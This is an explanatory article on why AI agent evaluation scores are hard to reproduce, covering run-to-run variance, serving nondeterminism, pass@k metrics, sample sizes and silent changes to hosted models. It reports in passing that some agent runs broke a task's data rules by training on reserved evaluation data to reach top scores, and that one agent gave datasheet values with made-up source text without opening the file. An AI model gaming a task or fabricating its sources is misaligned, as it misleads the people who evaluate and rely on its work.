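# Reproducing AI agent evaluations when versions change and transcripts are private

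## What does it mean to reproduce an agent evaluation?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions through tools over many steps. It can open files, run programs, search the web or change a database, and then use the results to choose its next step. An agent evaluation gives an agent a set of tasks, checks how each one ended and reports a score, often the share of tasks solved. Reproducing an evaluation loosely means getting the same result again. This is difficult because the score depends on the whole software setup, but usually only the model's name appears beside the score.

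Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) begin *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* with two reports of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The scores were about ten points apart, though both were for nominally the same model from the same provider. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still didn't know which one to cite. One report used the benchmark's official agent loop and the other used a custom one, and the official loop's version tag had moved in the meantime. They thought both reports were reasonable, but too little was published to tell whether the scores were comparable.

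### One run, from instruction to grade

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. For example, in a task adapted from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent has to fix a web application that lets people log in with an empty password.

The evaluation software first sets up a test environment, typically a container (an isolated, disposable copy of a computer system) that holds the application's code. The harness, which is the software around the model, then assembles the first input and sends it to the model. This input contains general instructions, the task text, and a list of tools with the format for calling each one. The model's reply includes a tool call, such as a request to read the file that handles logins. The model can't open the file itself, so the harness parses the request, carries it out inside the container, and adds the tool result (here, the file's contents)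 to the next input. The next reply might contain an edit to the file, and the one after that a command to run the tests.

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the loop more formally. At each step, the system takes an observation from the environment, retrieves relevant memory, proposes an action, validates it and executes it. Execution changes both the environment and the memory, and the next step starts from there. Mistakes can therefore affect later steps. For example, a model that misreads the first file will base its later edits on that misreading.

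The loop stops when the model signals it has finished, or when the run hits a limit on steps, time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Then the grader, the logic that scores the attempt, runs. For the password task, the grader could be two unit tests, one for an empty password and one for a null value. SWE-bench Verified also requires that the fix not break any test that passed before.

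Anthropic distinguishes the transcript (the step-by-step record of a run) from the outcome (the state of the environment when the run ends). For example, an agent may finish by saying that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### The parts behind a score

Anthropic's guide states outright that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness working together. The full list of things that shape the number is longer:

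- The model, down to the exact snapshot, since a provider can point the same name at a new one.
- The serving setup: the provider, the endpoint (the network address through which a provider serves a hosted model), the software that runs the model and the sampling settings. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, note that Microsoft's Azure service may reject a prompt that goes through on OpenAI's own interface. In the results, that rejection looks the same as incompetence.
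- The harness. Zhu and colleagues compare one harness whose prompt runs to about 200 words with another at about 2,000, which adds worked examples and a planning procedure. Parsing matters too: a strict parser treats a stray comma as a failed tool call, and a lenient one repairs it and moves on.
- The environment, including installed software and any live websites. When researchers took a fixed snapshot of the web pages behind BrowseComp, a web-browsing benchmark, they found that many of the original answers had drifted or become inaccessible.
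- The task set. The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and running an agent on all of them costs thousands of dollars per model. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that some papers report a subset without saying so.
- The grader. Anthropic describes a flaw that an audit of the Terminal-Bench benchmark turned up: tests looked for a script at a file path that the task text never gave, so an agent could fail through no fault of its own.
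- The reporting rule, which is the procedure that turns runs into a published score, including how it counts failed or skipped runs. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, went through 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models. Not one reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score.

Other researchers cut the list differently. Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *HEPTABench*, a framework for testing agents on particle physics problems, use six factors: task, scaffolding, model, harness, tools and skills, and provider. They record the execution environment and the cost limits separately. (By "scaffolding" they mean the prompts and files that come with a task. Many other papers use "scaffold" for the harness, which is a good way to get confused.) They also offer a compact notation:

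τ ~ p(τ | C),  S = R(τ)

Here C is the complete configuration, τ is the trajectory of one run, R is the grading rule and S is the run's credit. The first part means that each run is a random draw from a distribution determined by the configuration. The second means that the credit depends only on the trajectory and the grading rule. A reporting rule then combines the credits from all the runs into one figure.

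### Re-scoring, re-running and replication

"Reproducing" a result can mean three different things. Re-scoring recomputes the result from the old trajectories. Re-running generates new trajectories with the same configuration. Replication tests the same claim on newly collected runs, possibly with a changed agent or setup.

The traditional definitions of reproducibility do little to clarify what it means for agent evaluations. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for work with the original data and code, and "replicability" for studies that collect new data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results have been confirmed, used to define its two terms the opposite way from other fields but has since swapped them, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. Even after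 the swap, the two organizations would arguably classify a re-run of an agent differently. The National Academies would count it as replication because it collects new data, while ACM would call the result "reproduced" because the re-run uses the same setup. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) distinguishes three types of reproducibility alone. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues concluded in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) that repeating a study on a commercial model that has since changed fits neither ACM definition.

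Re-scoring needs the saved records, the grader and the reporting rule, but it avoids the expense of running the agent. It also depends on the quality of the records. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls for an identifier that ties each prompt to its output, trace, score and system configuration. The paper's own comparison shows the need for one. Two systems both failed on 28 prompts, and the records were not enough to determine whether the tasks were hard, something the tasks required was unavailable, or the models shared a limitation.

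If re-scoring gives the published number, that number follows from the runs, but this isn't evidence that the agent would do as well a second time. If re-scoring under the same rule gives a different number, someone made an error or left out a step, because the agent's runs haven't changed. The exception is when the grader is a language model, since its judgements can vary. A reader can also apply a different rule to the same records. Masters and colleagues did this with saved benchmark outputs and moved scores by as much as 20.9 percentage points. On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

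Re-running an evaluation requires much more. The outsider must obtain the same agent version (the combination of model, harness release and configuration), serving setup, environment and tasks, and must pay for the runs. Published descriptions often lack the detail this requires. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored eight papers on agent benchmarks and found none that identified its environment by a digest, a code computed from the exact contents of a container image. Several gave a version tag, which the maintainers can later move to a different image. A single auditor scored the papers in one pass, so the finer grades are rough, but checking whether a paper prints a digest takes little judgement.

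A re-run that matches the original result shows that the setup, as described, produces it. A mismatch is harder to interpret because it could come from chance, an undisclosed setting or a change to the hosted model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that even with an unchanged agent, single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Often, a re-run isn't possible at all. Angermeir and colleagues picked 18 software engineering studies that used OpenAI models and seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five were complete enough to run. None of the five reproduced fully, two seemed to reproduce in part and three did not reproduce. Their sample covered research with language models in general, and agent evaluations have more components that could be missing.

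Replication requires a claim that still makes sense apart from the original agent version, such as "These tools make agents more accurate" rather than "This agent solved 62% of these tasks in March." A successful replication shows that the claim still holds when circumstances change, which a re-run can't show. It doesn't show that the original number was right, because that number may have come from a faulty grader even though the general claim was true.

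A failed replication doesn't prove that the original result was wrong, either. The National Academies' report makes this point about science in general, and results from Menzo and colleagues illustrate it. Adding symbolic mathematics tools raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on eight particle decay problems from 8% to 79%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in every trial with only its built-in tools. An attempt to replicate the improvement on GPT-5.5 would fail because its success rate was already 100%, but the Haiku result would still hold.

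### An invented example with 500 tasks

Suppose a company announces that its coding agent fixed 310 of 500 bugs, or 62%. The company also claims that the agent does better when the harness includes an instruction to write a test before changing the code.

In 20 of the 190 failures, the container crashed before the agent did anything. A reader with the transcripts can re-score the evaluation by finding and excluding those 20 runs, which gives 310 of 480, or 64.6%. Whether 62% or 64.6% is the better figure depends on what the score is for. A reader with access to the same agent version can re-run all 500 tasks and might get 301, or 60.2%, which is well within ordinary variation. A reader with a different agent can try the test-first instruction and see whether it helps. The table shows what happens to each check when one thing changes and the rest stays the same.

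| Event | Re-scoring | Re-running | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider retires the model | Possible, if the records are public | Impossible, unless the model's weights are public | Possible on another model |
| The company updates the harness | Possible, if the records are public | Possible only with the old release, and only while it still works with the endpoint | Possible on the new release |
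| The company withholds the transcripts | Impossible for outsiders, unless they have the graded outputs | Possible, if the agent version, tasks and settings are available | Possible, but a disagreement is hard to explain |

The exception in the last row matters for coding. If the company keeps the transcripts private but releases the final code changes, anyone can apply them and rerun the unit tests. But they can't find out how the agent arrived at a fix, including whether it found the answer online. When a task tests the agent's process, such as whether it asks permission before deleting files, the final output may be useless.

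When all three events happen together and the company has released no outputs, an outsider can check the old claim only by replication. If the test-first instruction then fails to help on a newer agent, the outsider cannot tell whether the old claim was wrong or the new agent is different.

### Publishing something less than the transcript

A company that won't release transcripts can still release prompt shapes, workload profiles and behavioural verdicts along with a score. A prompt shape is the structure of the agent's input (roles, order, fields, lengths, tools declared) without the full text. A workload profile summarises the tasks run and the resources used, such as the task mix, turns, tokens, tool calls, time and cost. A behavioural verdict is a recorded judgement, made under a stated rule, on whether a stated behaviour occurred in a run.

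These descriptive terms have working definitions, and other documents may use them differently. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 2026, says consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

"Workload profile" comes closest to having a standard meaning. Mondal and Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Workload Profiles for Large Language Model Serving*, define 25 of them, including one for agents that assumes 3 to 20 steps per task. Their document is an individual Internet-Draft, which has no standing as a standard, and its listed expiry date was 12 October 2026. It covers testing how fast a serving system runs and excludes the correctness of the model's output. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), also concerned with serving systems, defines an agentic workload differently, as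 a distribution of executions summarised by four factors that include the mix of requests and the set of tools and environments.

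## How much do results vary when nothing is deliberately changed?

An agent that attempts the same tasks twice usually gets two different scores, even if the model, harness and settings stay the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent configuration that scored 0.054 higher than the baseline on a family of tasks. The author then ran each configuration three times, and the lead disappeared because it had come from a single unusually low baseline score. Fixed tests graded the work, so the grader didn't cause the difference.

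The total score can also hide much of the variation. *WatchPoint* (2026) tests coding agents with a simulated user who gives feedback only after a first attempt has failed. First attempts should therefore have the same results with or without the simulated user, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail. If those flips were independent and equally likely in either direction, they would typically change the total by only about 11 tasks (the square root of 113), or 1.1 percentage points.

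Results also vary between repeated runs on smaller task sets. *ReFold* (2026) ran seven agent configurations twice on the same 50 tasks. One configuration's total rose only from 37 to 39, but its second run failed three tasks that the first had solved and solved five that the first had failed. Six of the seven totals changed by one to three tasks. The seventh rose from 17 to 25, and that configuration ran closest to the limit on how much text the model can take in.

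### Why temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token from the probabilities the model produces. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always give the same output, but rounding often makes the outputs differ.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

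Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes between runs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, point to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU (the type of chip that runs most models). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, rejects this explanation because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results. It attributes the changes to batching, in which a server processes many users' requests together. The server adjusts its calculation to the size of the batch, which changes the order of the additions, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

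There is good evidence that batching can change a model's output. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load on a server changed the model's answers on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about Richard Feynman to a model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. When the company switched to calculations that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

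Rounding errors are tiny, so they change the output only where two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one response, while "have" was ahead by 0.01 points in another. They also ran a small reasoning model at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy on a set of competition maths problems across these combinations was 9.15 percentage points with a common 16-bit number format and zero with 32-bit numbers. So even someone with the model's weights may not reproduce a score on different chips.

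Software that removes this variation exists, but it has been slow. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server whose throughput fell by 56% when one request in a batch required deterministic output, and suggests that this slowdown may be why providers rarely use deterministic output for live traffic. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of two popular serving systems took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. Their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time, so speed may soon no longer be a strong reason to avoid deterministic output.

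The existing deterministic modes also miss some sources of variation. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes in the same two serving systems. On one small model, Gemma3-4B, every configuration gave mismatches when they varied the batch, split the prompt differently or reused stored calculations. The mismatches were in the model's raw output numbers, and many wouldn't change the chosen token.

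Full determinism would make a score repeatable, but the score might not be representative of those that equally reasonable wordings of the task would produce. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026), committees of five agents deliberated for 20 rounds. On a deterministic setup, exact repeats were identical, but small rewordings that kept the scenario's meaning still made the discussions diverge and sometimes changed the final decision.

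### Tools, machines and graders

Tool results can vary too. If a test command prints how long it took, the model's next input will differ slightly from run to run. A slow reply from the model's server can also push a run over its time limit.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on computing resources. The score was 6 points higher under the loosest limit than under the strictest. Up to three times the benchmark's recommended resources, the increase mainly stopped containers from crashing, and the score stayed within noise. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks they couldn't solve before, for example by installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

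Anthropic changed these limits on purpose, but an outsider who repeats an evaluation may change them by accident. The company recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. It also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, though it hasn't measured this formally. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to reset the limits in version 4.0, which gives every task eight hours and has fewer timeouts.

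A language model used as a grader adds its own variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6 across three repeats of the whole evaluation. Grading one fixed set of transcripts three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79, respectively. Three repeats give only a rough estimate, but the grader's contribution is clearly not negligible.

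### How one token becomes a different strategy

The largest measurement of run-to-run variation on a standard benchmark is in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus. They collected 60,000 transcripts on SWE-bench Verified, using 12 configurations that combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperatures. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks.

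The gap between the best and worst sweeps within a configuration ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.8 points. These figures are consistent, because the range of ten draws from a normal distribution averages about three standard deviations.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation. For Qwen3-32B with the simpler harness, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 points at the recommended temperature to 1.2 at temperature 0. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, temperature 0 also cut the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for reproducibility may measure a weaker agent and still not get a repeatable score.

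The researchers also looked for the first token at which two runs on the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at token 5 at its usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the transcript. Each token becomes part of the input for every later one, so an early difference can grow.

In one example, Qwen3-32B was run twice at temperature 0 on the same task, making a class in the Django web framework easier to loop over. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical. At token 94, one run turned to searching for the class and the other to checking the source code. In the first run, the model searched only the file it guessed was relevant. The guess was right, but the model inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second run, it searched the whole directory, examined the code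 more carefully and solved the task.

Most early differences in wording have less effect than that. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared the actions in ten runs on each of 100 tasks. By the second step, runs had taken different actions on 50.5% of tasks with a Llama model, but on only 4–6% with Claude and GPT-5. Tasks with longer runs also had more distinct sequences of actions, but length may not be the cause, since hard tasks could produce both.

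### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Repeated runs make it possible to report more than an average. Suppose there are N tasks, the agent makes m runs on each, and cᵢ of the runs on task i succeed. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Three common measures are then:

pass@1 = (1/N) Σᵢ cᵢ/m

pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ [C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

Pass@1 estimates the chance that a single run succeeds. Pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which suits a user who can check the answers and keep a good one. Pass^k estimates the chance that all k runs succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where an agent has to get the same request right every time.

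For example, suppose the agent solves a task in 6 of 10 runs, and k = 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. Four of those choices contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 96.7%. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 16.7%.

Two agents can have the same pass@1 but differ in how consistently they solve each task. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does an agent that solves every task half the time. The first agent's pass@5 and pass^5 are both 50%, while the second's are about 97% and 3%.

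Real agents fall in between. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* tested DeepSWE-preview with two harnesses. With the fuller one, the agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 15.5% on all five (pass^5). Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved about 61% of their retail tasks on one attempt, but only about 25% on every one of eight attempts.

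If runs are independent and pᵢ is the true chance of solving task i, the variance of the score from one sweep of N tasks is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N². A task that the agent always solves or always fails adds nothing to the variance, and a task it solves half the time adds the most. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16, which accounted for all the variation in its pass counts. A standard deviation measured on one agent and benchmark may therefore be wrong for another, especially if the second agent solves nearly every task.

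### Fifty-two runs of the same agent

Benchmark scores average over many tasks, but *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports 584 runs of a single task. In each run, the agent had to improve working code that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The researchers scored the resulting model on a million flights that the agent never saw, using AUC, the chance that the model ranks a late flight above an on-time one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The starting code scored 0.7148.

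The first of three studies tried six harnesses on six hosted models, mostly with three runs per pairing of harness and model. The second ran all six pairings of three harnesses and two models 52 times each. The third ran the same three harnesses 52 times each on a larger model.

In the second study, identical runs varied more than the six pairings differed from one another. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, while the pairings' average scores spanned 0.0095. Scoring error was about 0.0005, too small to explain the variation between runs. In comparisons of two pairings on the same model, using three runs of each, the weaker pairing scored higher in 28–44% of the possible draws.

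Larger effects were easier to see. In the second study, every run that obeyed the rules beat the starting code. In the third, the larger model raised the average by 0.0091, more than seven standard errors from zero, but someone who ran each model once would still have picked the smaller one as the better model 28% of the time. The gain also depended on the harness. It was 0.0152 with pi and 0.0055 with OpenCode.

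Ten of the 312 runs in the second study broke the task's data rules, and these included the seven highest scores in the study. Five of the ten trained on labelled data that the rules reserved for evaluation, and five computed features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. Removing the ten runs lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the spread between the pairings' averages. Anyone who runs an agent many times and publishes the best result therefore risks publishing one that broke the rules. The researchers found the violations by tracing and reading the code the agents delivered, which a reader with only the scores couldn't do.

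Costs varied far more than scores. In the first study, one job on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash cost an average of $0.08 through pi and $1.86 through Claude Code, at list prices. Most of the gap came from prompt caching, in which a provider stores its work on the part of a conversation it has already processed and charges less when the harness sends that part again. The provider served 97–98% of pi's input from the cache, but only 2–11% of Claude Code's. If it had served the same share of Claude Code's input from the cache as pi's, the Claude Code runs would have cost about $0.20 on average.

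Claude Code cached 96–97% of its input on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the same provider, but the caching failure recurred on DeepSeek V4 Pro, where the other harnesses cached most of their input. The failure therefore depended on the combination of harness and model, and the researchers didn't establish its cause. Three identical runs of another harness, Hermes, cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09.

The study covers only one task, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to others. When the researchers tested the same programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement remained, though runs still varied more than pairings did. The study also used hosted models. The researchers fixed the harness versions and model names, but the providers controlled the builds, load and routing, and a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. The 0.0107 includes any such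 change. The larger model's runs showed no sign of drift, as their first and second halves had the same average to four decimal places, but this doesn't rule out changes elsewhere.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

The usual sample-size formula for comparing two agents is:

n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

Here n is the number of runs per arm (each side of the comparison), s is the run-to-run standard deviation, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. z_a sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5% significance. z_b sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference of size d if it exists, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

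The average of n runs has variance s²/n, so the difference between two such averages has variance 2s²/n. Detecting a difference of d with the chosen power requires d to be at least z_a + z_b standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula.

With s = 0.0107, from the flight-delay study, and d = 0.005, close to the widest gap between two harnesses on the same model in its second study (0.0053), n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0107² / 0.005², or about 72 runs per arm and 144 in total. Even 52 runs per pairing are too few to detect a gap of that size. Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many runs.

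For a benchmark with many tasks, n is the number of sweeps. The table applies the formula to the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, at the same significance and power.

| Standard deviation | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 8 sweeps per agent | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 points | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 1.8 points | 51 | 13 | 3 |

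At the median, detecting a one-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes 36 sweeps of 500 tasks for each of two agents, or 36,000 runs in total. Comparing two versions task by task may take fewer runs, but it requires the old version's verdicts on individual tasks, not just its overall score.

An outsider checking an old result often has a worse problem, because the old agent is gone and its developer published only one sweep. If both versions have a standard deviation of s between sweeps, the difference between the old score and the mean of n new sweeps has variance s²(1 + 1/n), which never falls below s² however many new sweeps the outsider runs. If s is 1.5 points, the smallest change the outsider could detect with 80% power is about 4.2 points, even with unlimited new sweeps.

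## Can a hosted model change while its name stays the same?

The provider of a hosted model can point the model's name at a different model, or keep the model and change how it runs, often without telling customers. So if an outsider re-runs an evaluation and the score falls by more than chance would explain, the agent may have changed since the original evaluation, even if the name of its hosted model is the same.

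### Aliases and snapshots

A snapshot is a release of a model whose weights (the numbers learned in training) the provider promises not to change. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect from one snapshot to another. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 was a snapshot, and claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of October 2025, Anthropic typically redirected its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot, and it advised customers to name a snapshot in production. If a paper gives only an alias, readers must work out which snapshot it pointed to when the evaluation ran.

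A name without a date isn't always an alias, though. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that undated names have been snapshots since the Claude 4.6 generation. So claude-sonnet-4-6 refers to one fixed release, even though claude-sonnet-4-5, which has the same format, was an alias.

Anthropic doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing snapshot name, but it can still change the router that assigns requests to servers, the safety classifiers and the code that picks each token. If a model starts to behave differently under the same snapshot name, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause.

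Outsiders also usually can't check directly whether a model's weights have changed, so they have to rely on what the provider says. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that a provider may modify the model itself in response to new jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. None of the provider incidents described below involved altered weights.

The system prompt, the instructions placed before the user's message, can also change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X.

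### How long a snapshot lasts

Retirement is usually easy to notice because requests to the model start failing. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown. Preview models may get only about two weeks' notice.

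| Model | Snapshot date | Notice given | Shutdown date | Full months from snapshot to shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 21 |

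OpenAI gave three months' notice of GPT-4.1's shutdown rather than six, and its schedule doesn't explain why. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* says the company has deprecated most of its models around a year after release. Using a dated name doesn't keep a model available for longer, since OpenAI is shutting down gpt-5 and gpt-5-2025-08-07 on the same day.

Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving model weights and hopes to make past models available again someday. Until then, a model that Anthropic has retired from its own service may still be available through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, which set their own retirement dates for the versions they operate. OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

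Retirement can also mean that a different model starts answering the same requests. According to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments on Azure to begin on 9 March 2026, about three weeks before it retired the model there. An evaluation running during the upgrade could have switched models partway through without returning an error.

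A provider can also withdraw a setting while the model is still available. Anthropic removed temperature and two related sampling settings from the 21 October 2026 version of its API (the interface programs use to call the model). Repeating an old Claude evaluation at temperature 0 now requires an earlier API version and a model older than Claude 4.7, because Claude 4.7 and later models reject any non-default value.

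### Faults that providers found in their own services

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the company began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests by mistake to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take much longer inputs. The fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The share also varied by where customers bought access, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

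Two other bugs overlapped with this one. In the first, a misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that didn't fit the context, so a few users who asked a question in English may have seen Thai characters in the answer.

A workaround for an earlier problem with numerical precision had hidden the other bug. Anthropic's models calculate token probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, moved some operations to 32-bit. The operations could then give different results for which token was most probable, and sometimes that token dropped out of consideration. Anthropic noticed this at temperature 0 in December 2024 and added the workaround. When it rewrote the code in August 2025, it removed the workaround and exposed the bug, which was in the step that finds the most probable tokens. That step sometimes gave completely wrong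 results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting. The company says the evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited even its own engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. An outsider who evaluated Sonnet 4 that August could have named the right snapshot and still measured a faulty service. They can't re-run the evaluation on Anthropic's API today because Anthropic retired the model there in June 2026.

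OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team had found no single large cause. The team ran evaluations on each type of hardware and removed some older machines that had slight performance problems. It also found that a bug in how the software restricted the choice of tokens had made some answers switch language mid-sentence. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

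The team also compared the raw tokens that reached the model over several months and found that OpenAI's software had begun adding two newline characters around the description of the tools. The team concluded that this didn't affect performance, but a customer sending the same request could not have known that the model's input had changed.

In other cases the model and its API stay the same and the product built on them changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding agent in spring 2026:

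- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
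- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later included one with a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Testing the same model through the API would have avoided all three changes, and setting the effort level explicitly in Claude Code would have avoided the first. Anthropic explained the change in effort in a message inside the product, but a reader who sees only a model name and a score wouldn't know which default applied.

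### One open model, fifteen providers

Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so comparing providers can show how much the serving setup matters. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research organisation Epoch AI reports testing several open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. It changed only the provider and averaged four runs for each.

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch's chart of scores for one model, GLM-4.6, across 15 providers. Together and Fireworks scored around 80%, while Mancer and AtlasCloud scored below 40%.

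Much of this gap probably came from failed requests. Epoch retried each question up to three times and then counted an error as a wrong answer. Under that rule, a model that would get 80% right scores 40% if half the questions still end in errors. Mancer returned errors for exceeding its rate limits, and both Mancer and AtlasCloud returned empty or cut-off answers. Fireworks did well through its own API but had both problems through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Epoch chose this scoring rule to compare providers, and it normally clears such errors before it publishes a model's score.

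Other faults changed the answers without causing an obvious error. Some providers allowed shorter outputs than they advertised. When Epoch ran another model, gpt-oss-120b, on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting didn't reach the model, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same. Epoch also found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models, and says launch bugs usually get fixed over time. A score from a model's first week may therefore be lower than one from a few months later, even with the same weights and provider.

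Epoch calls the provider the biggest source of variation in evaluation results, especially for open models, but also says the harness has the biggest effect on overall performance. Switching harnesses changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch compared providers on a question-and-answer test instead, so the two effects aren't directly comparable. Changing the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond gave averages from 74% to 80%, a difference within the noise for so few questions.

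A difference in serving can also disable an agent's tools. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, tested agents that extract figures from electronic component datasheets, using a setting that makes the model answer in a fixed format. The setting applied only to the final answer with Claude models, but with a Qwen model on a different serving system, it applied from the first token and blocked the token that begins a tool call. Qwen never opened the datasheet, yet it gave correct values along with made-up source text, and the grader passed it. Ye and Lin found the problem only in the log of tool calls.

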